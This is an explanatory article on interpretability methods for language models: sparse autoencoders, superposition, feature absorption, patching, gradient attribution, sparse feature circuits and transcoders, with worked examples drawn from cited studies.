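# Sparse transcoders and meta-SAEs: extending sparse autoencoders from single layers to circuits

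## Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out. An SAE covers one place in the network at a time. It shows what is present there, but not how it arose or what the network does with it afterwards. Researchers developed transcoders, meta-SAEs and several related methods, most of them from 2024 or later, to supply this missing information. The literature on SAEs is already large. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies on language alone.

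### The residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that depends only on the token. Each layer has two sublayers, attention followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each sublayer applies a matrix to the stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output to the stream. A later sublayer can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its negative. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

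Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a value for each of its neurons, passes each value through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector that it adds to the stream. The nonlinear step makes the computation hard to trace. Without it, the two matrices would combine into a single matrix that holds for every input, but with a ReLU between them, which neurons let a signal through depends on the input.

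The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons can be interpreted by looking at what they respond to, but others respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and supported the finding with seven lines of evidence. They also describe a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English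 dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and they make the connections between neurons hard to interpret too. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input or the task that the model represents, and the hypothesis assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons. However, these features interfere with each other, so when one is active, several others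 look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere, and a ReLU can filter out much of the faint noise.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to put them in. With dense features, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. (They also write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.)

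Superposition can't fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though the example involves no superposition. Their attempts to train language models with monosemantic neurons failed in this way, and they turned to decomposing the activations of a trained model instead.

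### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation vector **x** from some fixed place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8, and describes it with a longer vector **f** that is mostly zeros. It then tries to rebuild **x** from **f**:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

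Each entry of **f** is the activation of one latent, a learned unit that researchers hope will stand for a feature. (Many papers use "feature" for both, which hides the question of whether a given latent stands for anything.) A latent has an encoder vector, the row of the first matrix that decides how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction, the column of the second matrix that it adds to the output when it does. The full set of latents is the dictionary. Training minimises

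$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and *S* is a penalty on descriptions that use too much of the dictionary. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

L0, the number of latents active on a token (papers usually report its average), is the natural quantity to penalise, but it changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The main SAE variants differ in how they get around this. Bricken and colleagues apply a ReLU and penalise the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, as a smooth substitute for L0. TopK, adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), keeps the *k* largest activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask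 and Nanda, 2024), keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others (from one to more than 80 in the paper's tests). After training, it switches to a fixed threshold. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero, and leaves those above it unchanged. It penalises L0 itself, using an estimated slope near the threshold.

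Suppose the activation is **x** = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three latents with decoder directions **d₁** = (1, 0), **d₂** = (0, 1) and **d₃** = (0.6, 0.8), with no biases. Both 3**d₁** + 4**d₂** and 5**d₃** reconstruct **x** exactly. The first has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7, and the second has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5. At λ = 1 their losses are 7 and 5, so the description with one latent is preferred. But 4.5**d₃** has an even lower loss of 4.75, the sum of a squared error of 0.25 and an L1 of 4.5. The L1 penalty increases with the size of activations as well as their number, so training under it produces activations that are too small.

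The encoder also has to find the good description. Suppose the encoder vectors are the same as the decoder directions. Their dot products with **x** are 3, 4 and 5, and everything then hangs on the activation function:

| Activation function | Latent activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, no bias | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU, bias of −4 on each latent | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
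| TopK with *k* = 1, or JumpReLU with threshold 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

Plain ReLU lets all three latents fire. A bias low enough to stop the two unwanted ones from firing also reduces the wanted one's activation by 4. For the same reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for a separate threshold, which determines whether a latent fires without changing how strongly it fires.

Real SAEs are much larger and much less exact. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, the model's loss rose to that of a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. This is a large drop in performance, so any explanation in terms of latents leaves out part of what the model does. Better reconstruction would not guarantee a better explanation. As they point out, an SAE of unlimited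 width could have a separate latent for every activation, which would allow it to reconstruct them all but explain nothing.

### Splitting and absorption

The latents an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same one-layer model. The one with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 strings, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. They call this feature splitting. It is fairly harmless, because the narrow latents together cover roughly what the broad one did, and researchers can choose the level of detail that suits their work.

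Feature absorption is worse, because a latent that seems to represent a feature fails to fire on some tokens that have it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked at an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B with a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on " short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction points about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main latent's does, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S information to the residual stream. Ablating the "short" latent badly damaged the model's ability to give the first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

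The sparsity penalty causes absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for the word and its first letter would need both to be active. Adding the S direction to the "short" latent gives the same reconstruction with one active latent. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser ones. For anyone tracing a computation, an inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

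### Circuits, ablation and patching

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In InceptionV1, for example, they traced how the network builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. Later work on language models often uses the word more loosely, for any set of components responsible for a behaviour, not necessarily the smallest such set.

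Researchers can test whether a component is responsible for a behavior by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average over a dataset and measuring how the output changes. When the component is an SAE latent, substituting the SAE's reconstruction also discards everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original activation, which gives **x** + *W*<sub>dec</sub>(**f′** − **f**), where **f′** is the edited set of latent activations. This keeps the SAE's error in place, so it doesn't distort the measurement.

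Patching is more selective because it overwrites an activation with the one from a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the MLP outputs from the Louvre prompt, inserts them one layer at a time while the model runs on the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome". Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the patch picks out the components that handle the landmark's identity. It will miss any component that behaves the same way on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

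The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different answers. If a neuron fires only when A and B are both present, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not recover it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no effect. Real models contain versions of the second case. After researchers disable an important attention head, a backup head sometimes takes over, which makes the disabled head look much less important than it was. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

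Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a patch that changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway to the output, which the model had not been using before the patch.

### Three questions about latents

One way to extend SAEs towards circuits is to study how latents in different layers affect each other. SAEs at layers 5 and 10 may both have interpretable latents, but they don't explain what the attention and MLP sublayers between them compute. Transcoders address the MLP part by predicting an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs either the input or the output from itself.

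It can also mean asking what a single latent is made of. In the worked example, the sparsity penalty favoured **d₃** even though it equals 0.6**d₁** + 0.8**d₂**. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and then only one has to fire. Meta-SAEs are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE to look for the simpler parts. They can split a "blue square" latent into such parts, but they don't show which earlier layer detected the blue.

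Another question is which units together carry out a task, such as naming the city a landmark is in. Many latents are active on any prompt, and many of those are irrelevant to the answer. Finding latents that tend to fire together is a start, but Lamsiyah and colleagues consider it weak evidence of a mechanism. Claiming to have found a circuit also means claiming that particular units depend on particular others, and those dependencies must be tested separately.

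## Why separately trained autoencoders do not show how features interact

Suppose researchers have trained one SAE on the input to an MLP and another on its output. A latent in the first fires on surnames, and a latent in the second fires on academic citations. The SAEs don't show whether the model uses the surname to recognise the citation, because any computation linking the two latents happens in the MLP between them.

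Let *f*<sub>i</sub> be the activation of latent *i* before the MLP and *g*<sub>j</sub> the activation of latent *j* after it. Then

$$g_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_k a_{jk}\,\phi\Big(r_k + \sum_i c_{ki} f_i\Big)\Big)$$

where *k* runs over the neurons, φ is their nonlinear function, and σ is the activation function of the second SAE. The number *c*<sub>ki</sub> is how strongly latent *i*'s decoder direction drives neuron *k*, and *a*<sub>jk</sub> is how strongly neuron *k* drives latent *j*. The term *r*<sub>k</sub> holds the neuron's bias, plus its input from whatever the first SAE failed to reconstruct.

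If most of these numbers were zero, one could trace the path from *i* to *j* through a handful of neurons. But SAE directions are usually spread across nearly all the neurons, so one latent affects another through thousands of them, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a circuit including all those neurons is far too large to study, and that the usual methods for avoiding this don't separate what the MLP does on one input from what it does in general.

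### Activation times gradient

The most common shortcut is to take a derivative. On a given input *x*, the attribution from latent *i* to latent *j* is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the slope of the later latent with respect to it:

$$A_{i\to j}(x) = f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{x}$$

If *g*<sub>j</sub> were a linear function of *f*<sub>i</sub>, this would be exactly the amount by which *g*<sub>j</sub> falls when *f*<sub>i</sub> is set to zero. It also takes less compute than ablation, which needs a separate run of the model for every latent, whereas a single backward pass gives the slopes for all the earlier latents.

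The trouble is that the slope is different on different inputs. If the neurons use ReLU and latent *j* is an active ReLU latent, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_i} = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} a_{jk}\,c_{ki}$$

The weights fix each product *a*<sub>jk</sub>*c*<sub>ki</sub>, but the sum includes only the neurons that are active, and a different input activates a different set. If latent *j* is itself off, the derivative is zero whatever the neurons do. (Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Their neurons don't switch cleanly on and off, but their slopes still vary with the input.)

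For example, suppose a later latent has the activation ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1.5), where *u* and *v* are the activations of two earlier latents. The later latent works roughly as an AND gate, since an input of strength 1 cannot activate it alone.

| Input | Later latent | Derivative in *u* | Attribution to *u* | Drop when *u* is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *u* = 1, *v* = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
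| *u* = 1, *v* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first input, the attribution to *u* is 1, but removing *u* lowers the output by only 0.5, because the output reaches zero when *u* is halfway down and can't fall any further. The attribution to *v* is also 1, so the two latents together get a credit of 2 for an output of 0.5. (The bias of −1.5 accounts for the difference. Gradient attributions do add up here if one counts the bias, but that doesn't make them predictions of what ablation would do.)

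On the second input the attribution is 0, and removing *u* changes nothing. Anyone who looked only at this input would wrongly conclude that *u* has no connection to the later latent.

Averaging the two derivatives doesn't help, because the mean is 0.5, a slope that neither input has. The mean matches the effect of removing *u* on the first input only by coincidence. If the threshold were 1.2 instead of 1.5, removing *u* would lower the output by 0.8, but the mean derivative would still be 0.5. The average also hides the important fact that this latent needs both of its inputs to activate.

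How much this matters in a language model depends on how much the slopes vary. In *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features by Using MLP Linearization*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in a two-layer model, for a latent that fires on the opening of a value in a Python dictionary. They took 48 inputs spread across the latent's range and computed the gradient of its score, before the SAE's ReLU, with respect to the vector entering the MLP. Among the 24 inputs with the highest scores, the gradients had a mean cosine similarity of 0.70 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). The mean similarity between those gradients and the gradients for the 24 lowest-scoring inputs was 0.11.

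They also tested the gradient's predictions by adding the decoder direction of each first-layer latent, one at a time, to the vector entering the second layer's MLP and measuring how the later latent's score changed. The predictions were good on a prompt that strongly activated the later latent and poor on one that did not. So the gradient is a fair guide to what affects a latent that is already active, but a poor guide to what would activate an inactive one, which we also need to know to understand how the model computes it.

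Gradients can be wrong even on inputs where a latent fires. For a latent that fires on the token "'t", as in "doesn't", the gradient indicated that attention was irrelevant, but ablating the attention output indicated that it mattered. However, the gradient also revealed something that the usual method of reading top examples had missed. One latent appeared to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, but tracing it back to the token embeddings suggested that it would also respond to a Hindi character, and running the model confirmed this. I think these cases show that gradients are good for generating hypotheses, which then have to be tested.

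The same study found that many first-layer latents contributed to the Python latent in the second layer, so even an accurate list of connections would have been long.

### Fitting a map between the latents

Another approach is to ignore the model's MLP and learn the connections from data. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman (2023), in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, tried this on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using existing SAEs before and after each MLP. They trained a matrix to predict the later latents' activations from the earlier ones, trained a small MLP on the same task, and compared the errors for each latent. They counted a latent as close to linear if the matrix's error was within 0.001 of the small MLP's after scaling. By this measure, 78% of latents were close to linear in layer 1, and 96%, 97%, 98% and 99.1% in layers 2 to 5.

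They then retrained the matrix on the near-linear latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, so that each later latent depended on few earlier ones. Some of the results are easy to interpret. One latent in layer 1 was the sum of 0.26 times a "former" latent, 0.23 times an "old" latent and 0.10 times a "young" latent, which is a kind of weighted OR. Another was 0.68 times a latent for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a latent for the same words shortly after a quotation, so it fires on "said" when no quotation comes before it.

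These percentages are weaker evidence for linear connections than they seem. Linear connections would be very good news because they are the same on every input. But most latents are off on most tokens, so a map that predicts roughly zero for a rare latent will have a small error whether or not it captures when the latent fires, and two such maps will also differ little in error. Riggs and colleagues call their cut-off somewhat arbitrary. The post does not report the autoencoders' L0, the model's next-token loss with the linear map in place, or whether the errors came from held-out text, all of which a reader asked about in a comment.

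A good prediction also may not reflect the model's own computation. The same researchers ran their test on attention and found that a linear map could predict many of the latents in its output from latents at the same token. Attention exists to bring in information from other tokens, so the map was probably exploiting correlations between latents rather than reproducing the model's computation. The researchers found this result weird, and they describe the work as correlational.

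The latents that the matrix predicted worst were mostly ones with very high activations on the first few tokens of a text or on its first full stop or line break. The small MLP predicted these better, but its hidden units were hard to interpret. Of 30 units inspected in layer 3, only one had a single clear meaning. Adding a sparsity penalty on the hidden units left about 25 active at a time in layer 1, but didn't make them significantly easier to interpret. Transcoders use a similar sparse hidden layer and learn it from the actual input and output of the model's MLP, with no SAE on either side. Jacobian SAEs, a later method, keep both SAEs and train them together so that their latents have few connections.

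### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, returned to gradients, and used them to find the latents and connections behind a particular behaviour. They also worked on Pythia-70M, with SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement. Given the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is", and asked how much it would change if a latent took its value from the other prompt. Patching every latent separately would be slow, so they estimated the effect:

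$$\text{effect of } a \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *m* is the output measure, and *a*<sub>clean</sub> and *a*<sub>patch</sub> are the latent's activations on the two prompts. This method is called attribution patching. When *a*<sub>patch</sub> is zero, the result is activation times gradient with the sign reversed.

They found the estimate accurate for most latents but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so in their experiments they used a version based on integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points between the two values. In the ReLU example, lowering *u* from 1 to 0 while *v* stays at 1 gives a slope of 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, which is the true effect of removing *u*. Unlike the average over inputs, this average is correct at any threshold,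 because the slopes are measured along the path that the ablation would take, but it still describes only one input.

The errors of these SAEs made up 1–15% of the variance. The researchers left them in place and treated each error as a node in the circuit, so the circuit shows how much of the behaviour runs through parts the SAEs didn't capture.

Edge weights come from the same kind of estimate. The weight of an edge from *u* to *d* is the change in *u* between the two prompts, times the derivative of *d* with respect to *u*, times the derivative of the output measure with respect to *d*. Between one layer's residual stream and the next, some of the influence flows through attention or MLP latents that have their own edges, so the method subtracts that part to avoid counting it twice. It then keeps the nodes and edges whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.

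To evaluate a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to that node's average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale from 0 (every node replaced) to 1 (the full model). They call this score faithfulness, but it measures only the output, so a circuit could score well without following the model's steps. Starting from layer 2, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half.

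The comparison somewhat favors the SAEs, because an error node is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Circuits small enough for people to read are also much less complete. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, and the resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a score of 0.21. The circuit describes a sensible procedure in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the clause, and attention carries the number information to the end of the clause, where further latents promote the matching verb form. But most of the model's performance on the task depends on something outside that circuit.

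### Following the edges in GPT-2 small

A later project replicated this method on GPT-2 small to see whether the edges could explain complete predictions on ordinary text. It used the gradient of the loss to pick out the most important latents in each sublayer, computed the edges between them, and corrected for double counting. The team's standard was that each step back through the graph should add to the explanation. They began with the single most important latent just before the output, on five prompts:

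| Prompt | Model's top prediction | Tokens that the top latent promoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | Code |

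By the team's count, only the closing-bracket latent and the "question" latent correctly indicated the next token. For each of these, the strongest upstream contributors were two latents with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations, and some of the same latents appeared in both graphs. These contributors do not explain why one prompt should end in a bracket and the other in "question".

The team concluded that local approximations built from ordinary SAEs could not be combined into a full explanation. There is good reason to expect this, because each derivative is accurate only near the current input, and a path through several MLPs multiplies several derivatives, so the errors can compound. But five prompts on one small model can't establish the general claim, and the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. If the SAEs had poor latents, better edges would not have made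 the graphs readable. The team suggested approximating the computation across layers instead, as cross-layer transcoders do, but they based this on Anthropic's published results with that method and did not test it on the same five prompts.

### What a connection on one input can show

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* argues that even if these practical problems were solved and an attribution gave the exact effect of one latent on another for a given input, it would not support a general claim. A latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent on one prompt may not do so on the next, where different neurons are active. The attribution also doesn't show which other latents could have activated the later one, because latents that were off on that prompt get an attribution of zero however strongly the weights connect them to it. Averaging attributions over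 many prompts gives a result that doesn't describe any particular prompt, as the ReLU example showed. Some later methods avoid gradients between latents and choose a circuit by fitting masks or regressions to many inputs.

Many useful questions are about specific behaviours. Someone who wants to know why a classifier makes a certain kind of mistake needs an explanation of that behaviour on the sort of data where it occurs. For example, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its outputs matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

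The researchers computed a circuit of 67 latents for the classifier, inspected them by hand, and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. For the group it classified least accurately, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after they retrained the classifier on the same biased data. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9% accuracy on profession. The researchers came close to that accuracy without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. They couldn't do the same with neurons, because almost none in the equivalent circuit were interpretable.

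This is better evidence for the usefulness of finding the right latents than for the usefulness of finding their connections. The researchers judged each latent by the text that activated it and by the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it, without using the edges. Edges did contribute in another of their experiments, which grouped thousands of contexts by the model's internal activity and computed a circuit for each group. One group, made up of contexts where the next word was "to", looked like a single behaviour, but its circuit had two largely separate paths to the output, one for phrases like "excited to" and one for phrases like "asked us to".

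## Transcoders: predicting a layer's output from its input

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict a single MLP's output vector from its input vector. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace a computation through a few dozen active latents instead of thousands of neurons.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the network has the same form as a ReLU SAE:

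$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here **x** is the MLP's input and **z** holds the activations of the latents. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

An SAE on the same MLP's output has the same equations, except that the MLP's output is both its input and its target. Its encoder therefore only has to represent an output the MLP has already computed, whereas the transcoder's encoder receives the MLP's input and has to carry out the computation as well.

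A transcoder is also an MLP, but it has more hidden units than the original and a penalty that keeps most of them off. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda gave each of its transcoders 24,576 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Training at this scale takes little compute. Each run in their main comparison used 60 million tokens of web text and took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU.

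### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of transcoders predates the circuits built on them. Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, call their version an "MLP stretcher" and credit the suggestion to Max Li. They reasoned that features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model, so they trained a wider, sparse network to match an MLP. The results seemed decent, but they did not pursue the idea.

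Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of early notes from its interpretability team, describes three SAE variants that predict later activations. The first predicts the MLP's neuron activations from their values before the nonlinearity. The second predicts the MLP's output from the residual stream before it, as a transcoder does, and the third does the same for attention. The team found interpretable latents with the first two but could not say whether they were better or worse than an ordinary SAE's. The notes already give the main reason to prefer such variants for studying circuits, which is that the sparse network's input and output weights connect directly to the residual stream.

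In a forum post of 30 April, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, Dunefsky (2024) presented a way to find circuits with transcoders. In May, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed the same architecture, which they called Skip SAE, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They trained one for every layer of GPT-2 small and compared it with an ordinary SAE trained on the MLP's output. The Skip SAE had better reconstruction and sparsity in 8 of the 12 layers. This reasonably surprised them, because the ordinary SAE receives as input the vector it has to reproduce.

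### A fixed connection between two latents

Suppose latent *i* is in one layer's transcoder and latent *j* is in a later layer's, both at the same token. Latent *j*'s pre-activation, its value before the ReLU, is **e**<sub>j</sub> · **r** + *b*<sub>j</sub>, where **e**<sub>j</sub> is its encoder vector and **r** is the residual stream entering its layer's MLP.

The stream is a running sum, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each earlier sublayer makes its own separate contribution to the pre-activation. If the earlier layer's transcoder is a good approximation, its output can take the place of the MLP's output in this sum. That output is a bias plus the decoder directions **d**<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by its latent's activation *z*<sub>i</sub>. Each latent therefore contributes separately too:

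$$\text{contribution of } i \text{ to } j \;=\; \underbrace{z_i(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{depends on the input}} \;\times\; \underbrace{(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)}_{\text{same on every input}}$$

The second factor is the virtual weight from *i* to *j*, called virtual because no single parameter in the model has that value. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states this factorisation as a formal result.

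For example, let latent *i* have the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and latent *j* the encoder vector (1, 0.5). The virtual weight from *i* to *j* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If latent *i* has an activation of 3, it contributes 3 to latent *j*'s pre-activation. If its activation is 0.5 on another input, it contributes 0.5, but the virtual weight is still 1. A latent with the decoder direction (0.5, −1) has a virtual weight of 0 to latent *j*, so it has no direct effect on *j* however strongly it activates.

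Now suppose latent *j* has a bias of −2 and nothing else contributes. It fires with strength 1 on the first input. On the second its pre-activation is −1.5, so it stays off. Activation times gradient would be zero for latent *i* on the second input, as it was for *u* in the ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1.5) example, but the virtual weight shows the connection on both inputs. A researcher can also compute virtual weights without running the model, and list every latent whose firing would raise or lower latent *j*'s pre-activation. Such a list could show whether a latent that responds to Polish surnames on one prompt would respond to English ones on another.

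An SAE latent on the MLP's output also has a decoder direction, whose dot product with a later encoder vector is fixed in the same way. But tracing what made that latent fire requires going back through all the MLP's neurons. A transcoder latent's activation depends instead on its own encoder vector and the residual stream before the MLP. That stream is also a sum of earlier outputs, so the same calculation can be repeated.

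The connections still depend on the input in two ways. First, a single virtual weight is the same on every input, but if latent *i* affects latent *k* only through latent *j*, the product of the two virtual weights applies only when *j* is active, because an inactive ReLU outputs zero. Second, each sublayer receives the stream through LayerNorm, which rescales it by an amount that depends on the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda measure this scale on each input and then treat it as a constant. The scale is the same for all direct contributions to one latent at one token, so it does not change their ranking.

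### Connections through attention heads

Latents at different tokens can affect each other only through attention. An attention head takes the stream at a source token, multiplies it by a matrix *W*<sub>OV</sub>, scales the result by an attention weight α, and adds it to the stream at the destination token. If latent *i* is at the source and latent *j* is at the destination in a later layer, then the contribution through that head is

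$$\alpha \, z_i \,\big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot W_{OV}^{\top}\mathbf{e}_j\big)$$

This is the earlier formula with **e**<sub>j</sub> multiplied by the transposed matrix, which gives the direction at the source token that would activate latent *j* through this head. In the example above, if *W*<sub>OV</sub> swaps the two coordinates, (1, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 1), and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 1.1. With an activation of 3 and an attention weight of 0.5, latent *i* contributes 3 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.65.

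The matrix is the same on every input, but the attention weights vary, so the method takes them from the model's run on a given input and treats them as constants. It can show what a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token.

Ge and colleagues used the same kind of analysis to explain a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on text inside square brackets. On a prompt with nested brackets, they found that a layer-0 latent for the opening bracket activates the bracket latent, mostly through one attention head, and a latent for the closing bracket suppresses it through the same head. At a token inside one pair of brackets, the opening-bracket latent contributed about 104% of the activation. At a token after an inner pair had closed, it contributed 314%, and negative contributions cancelled the excess. They analyzed the head's attention separately and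 found that it attends to brackets whatever the current token is.

### Searching for paths

A full graph of a prompt would include every active latent and every head at every token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda use a greedy search to keep the graph small. They start from one latent on one prompt and calculate how much every earlier latent, every head at every source token, and the token's embedding contribute to it. They keep the largest few contributions, calculate what contributed to each of those, and again keep only the largest. After a set number of rounds, they merge the paths into one graph, counting shared segments only once.

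On any one prompt, this gives the same numbers as multiplying activation by gradient in a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The gain comes from the replacement, which makes the slope between two active latents the same everywhere. The search can still miss a large positive and a large negative contribution to the same latent if they nearly cancel, because the latent's own contribution may then be too small for the search to keep and follow back.

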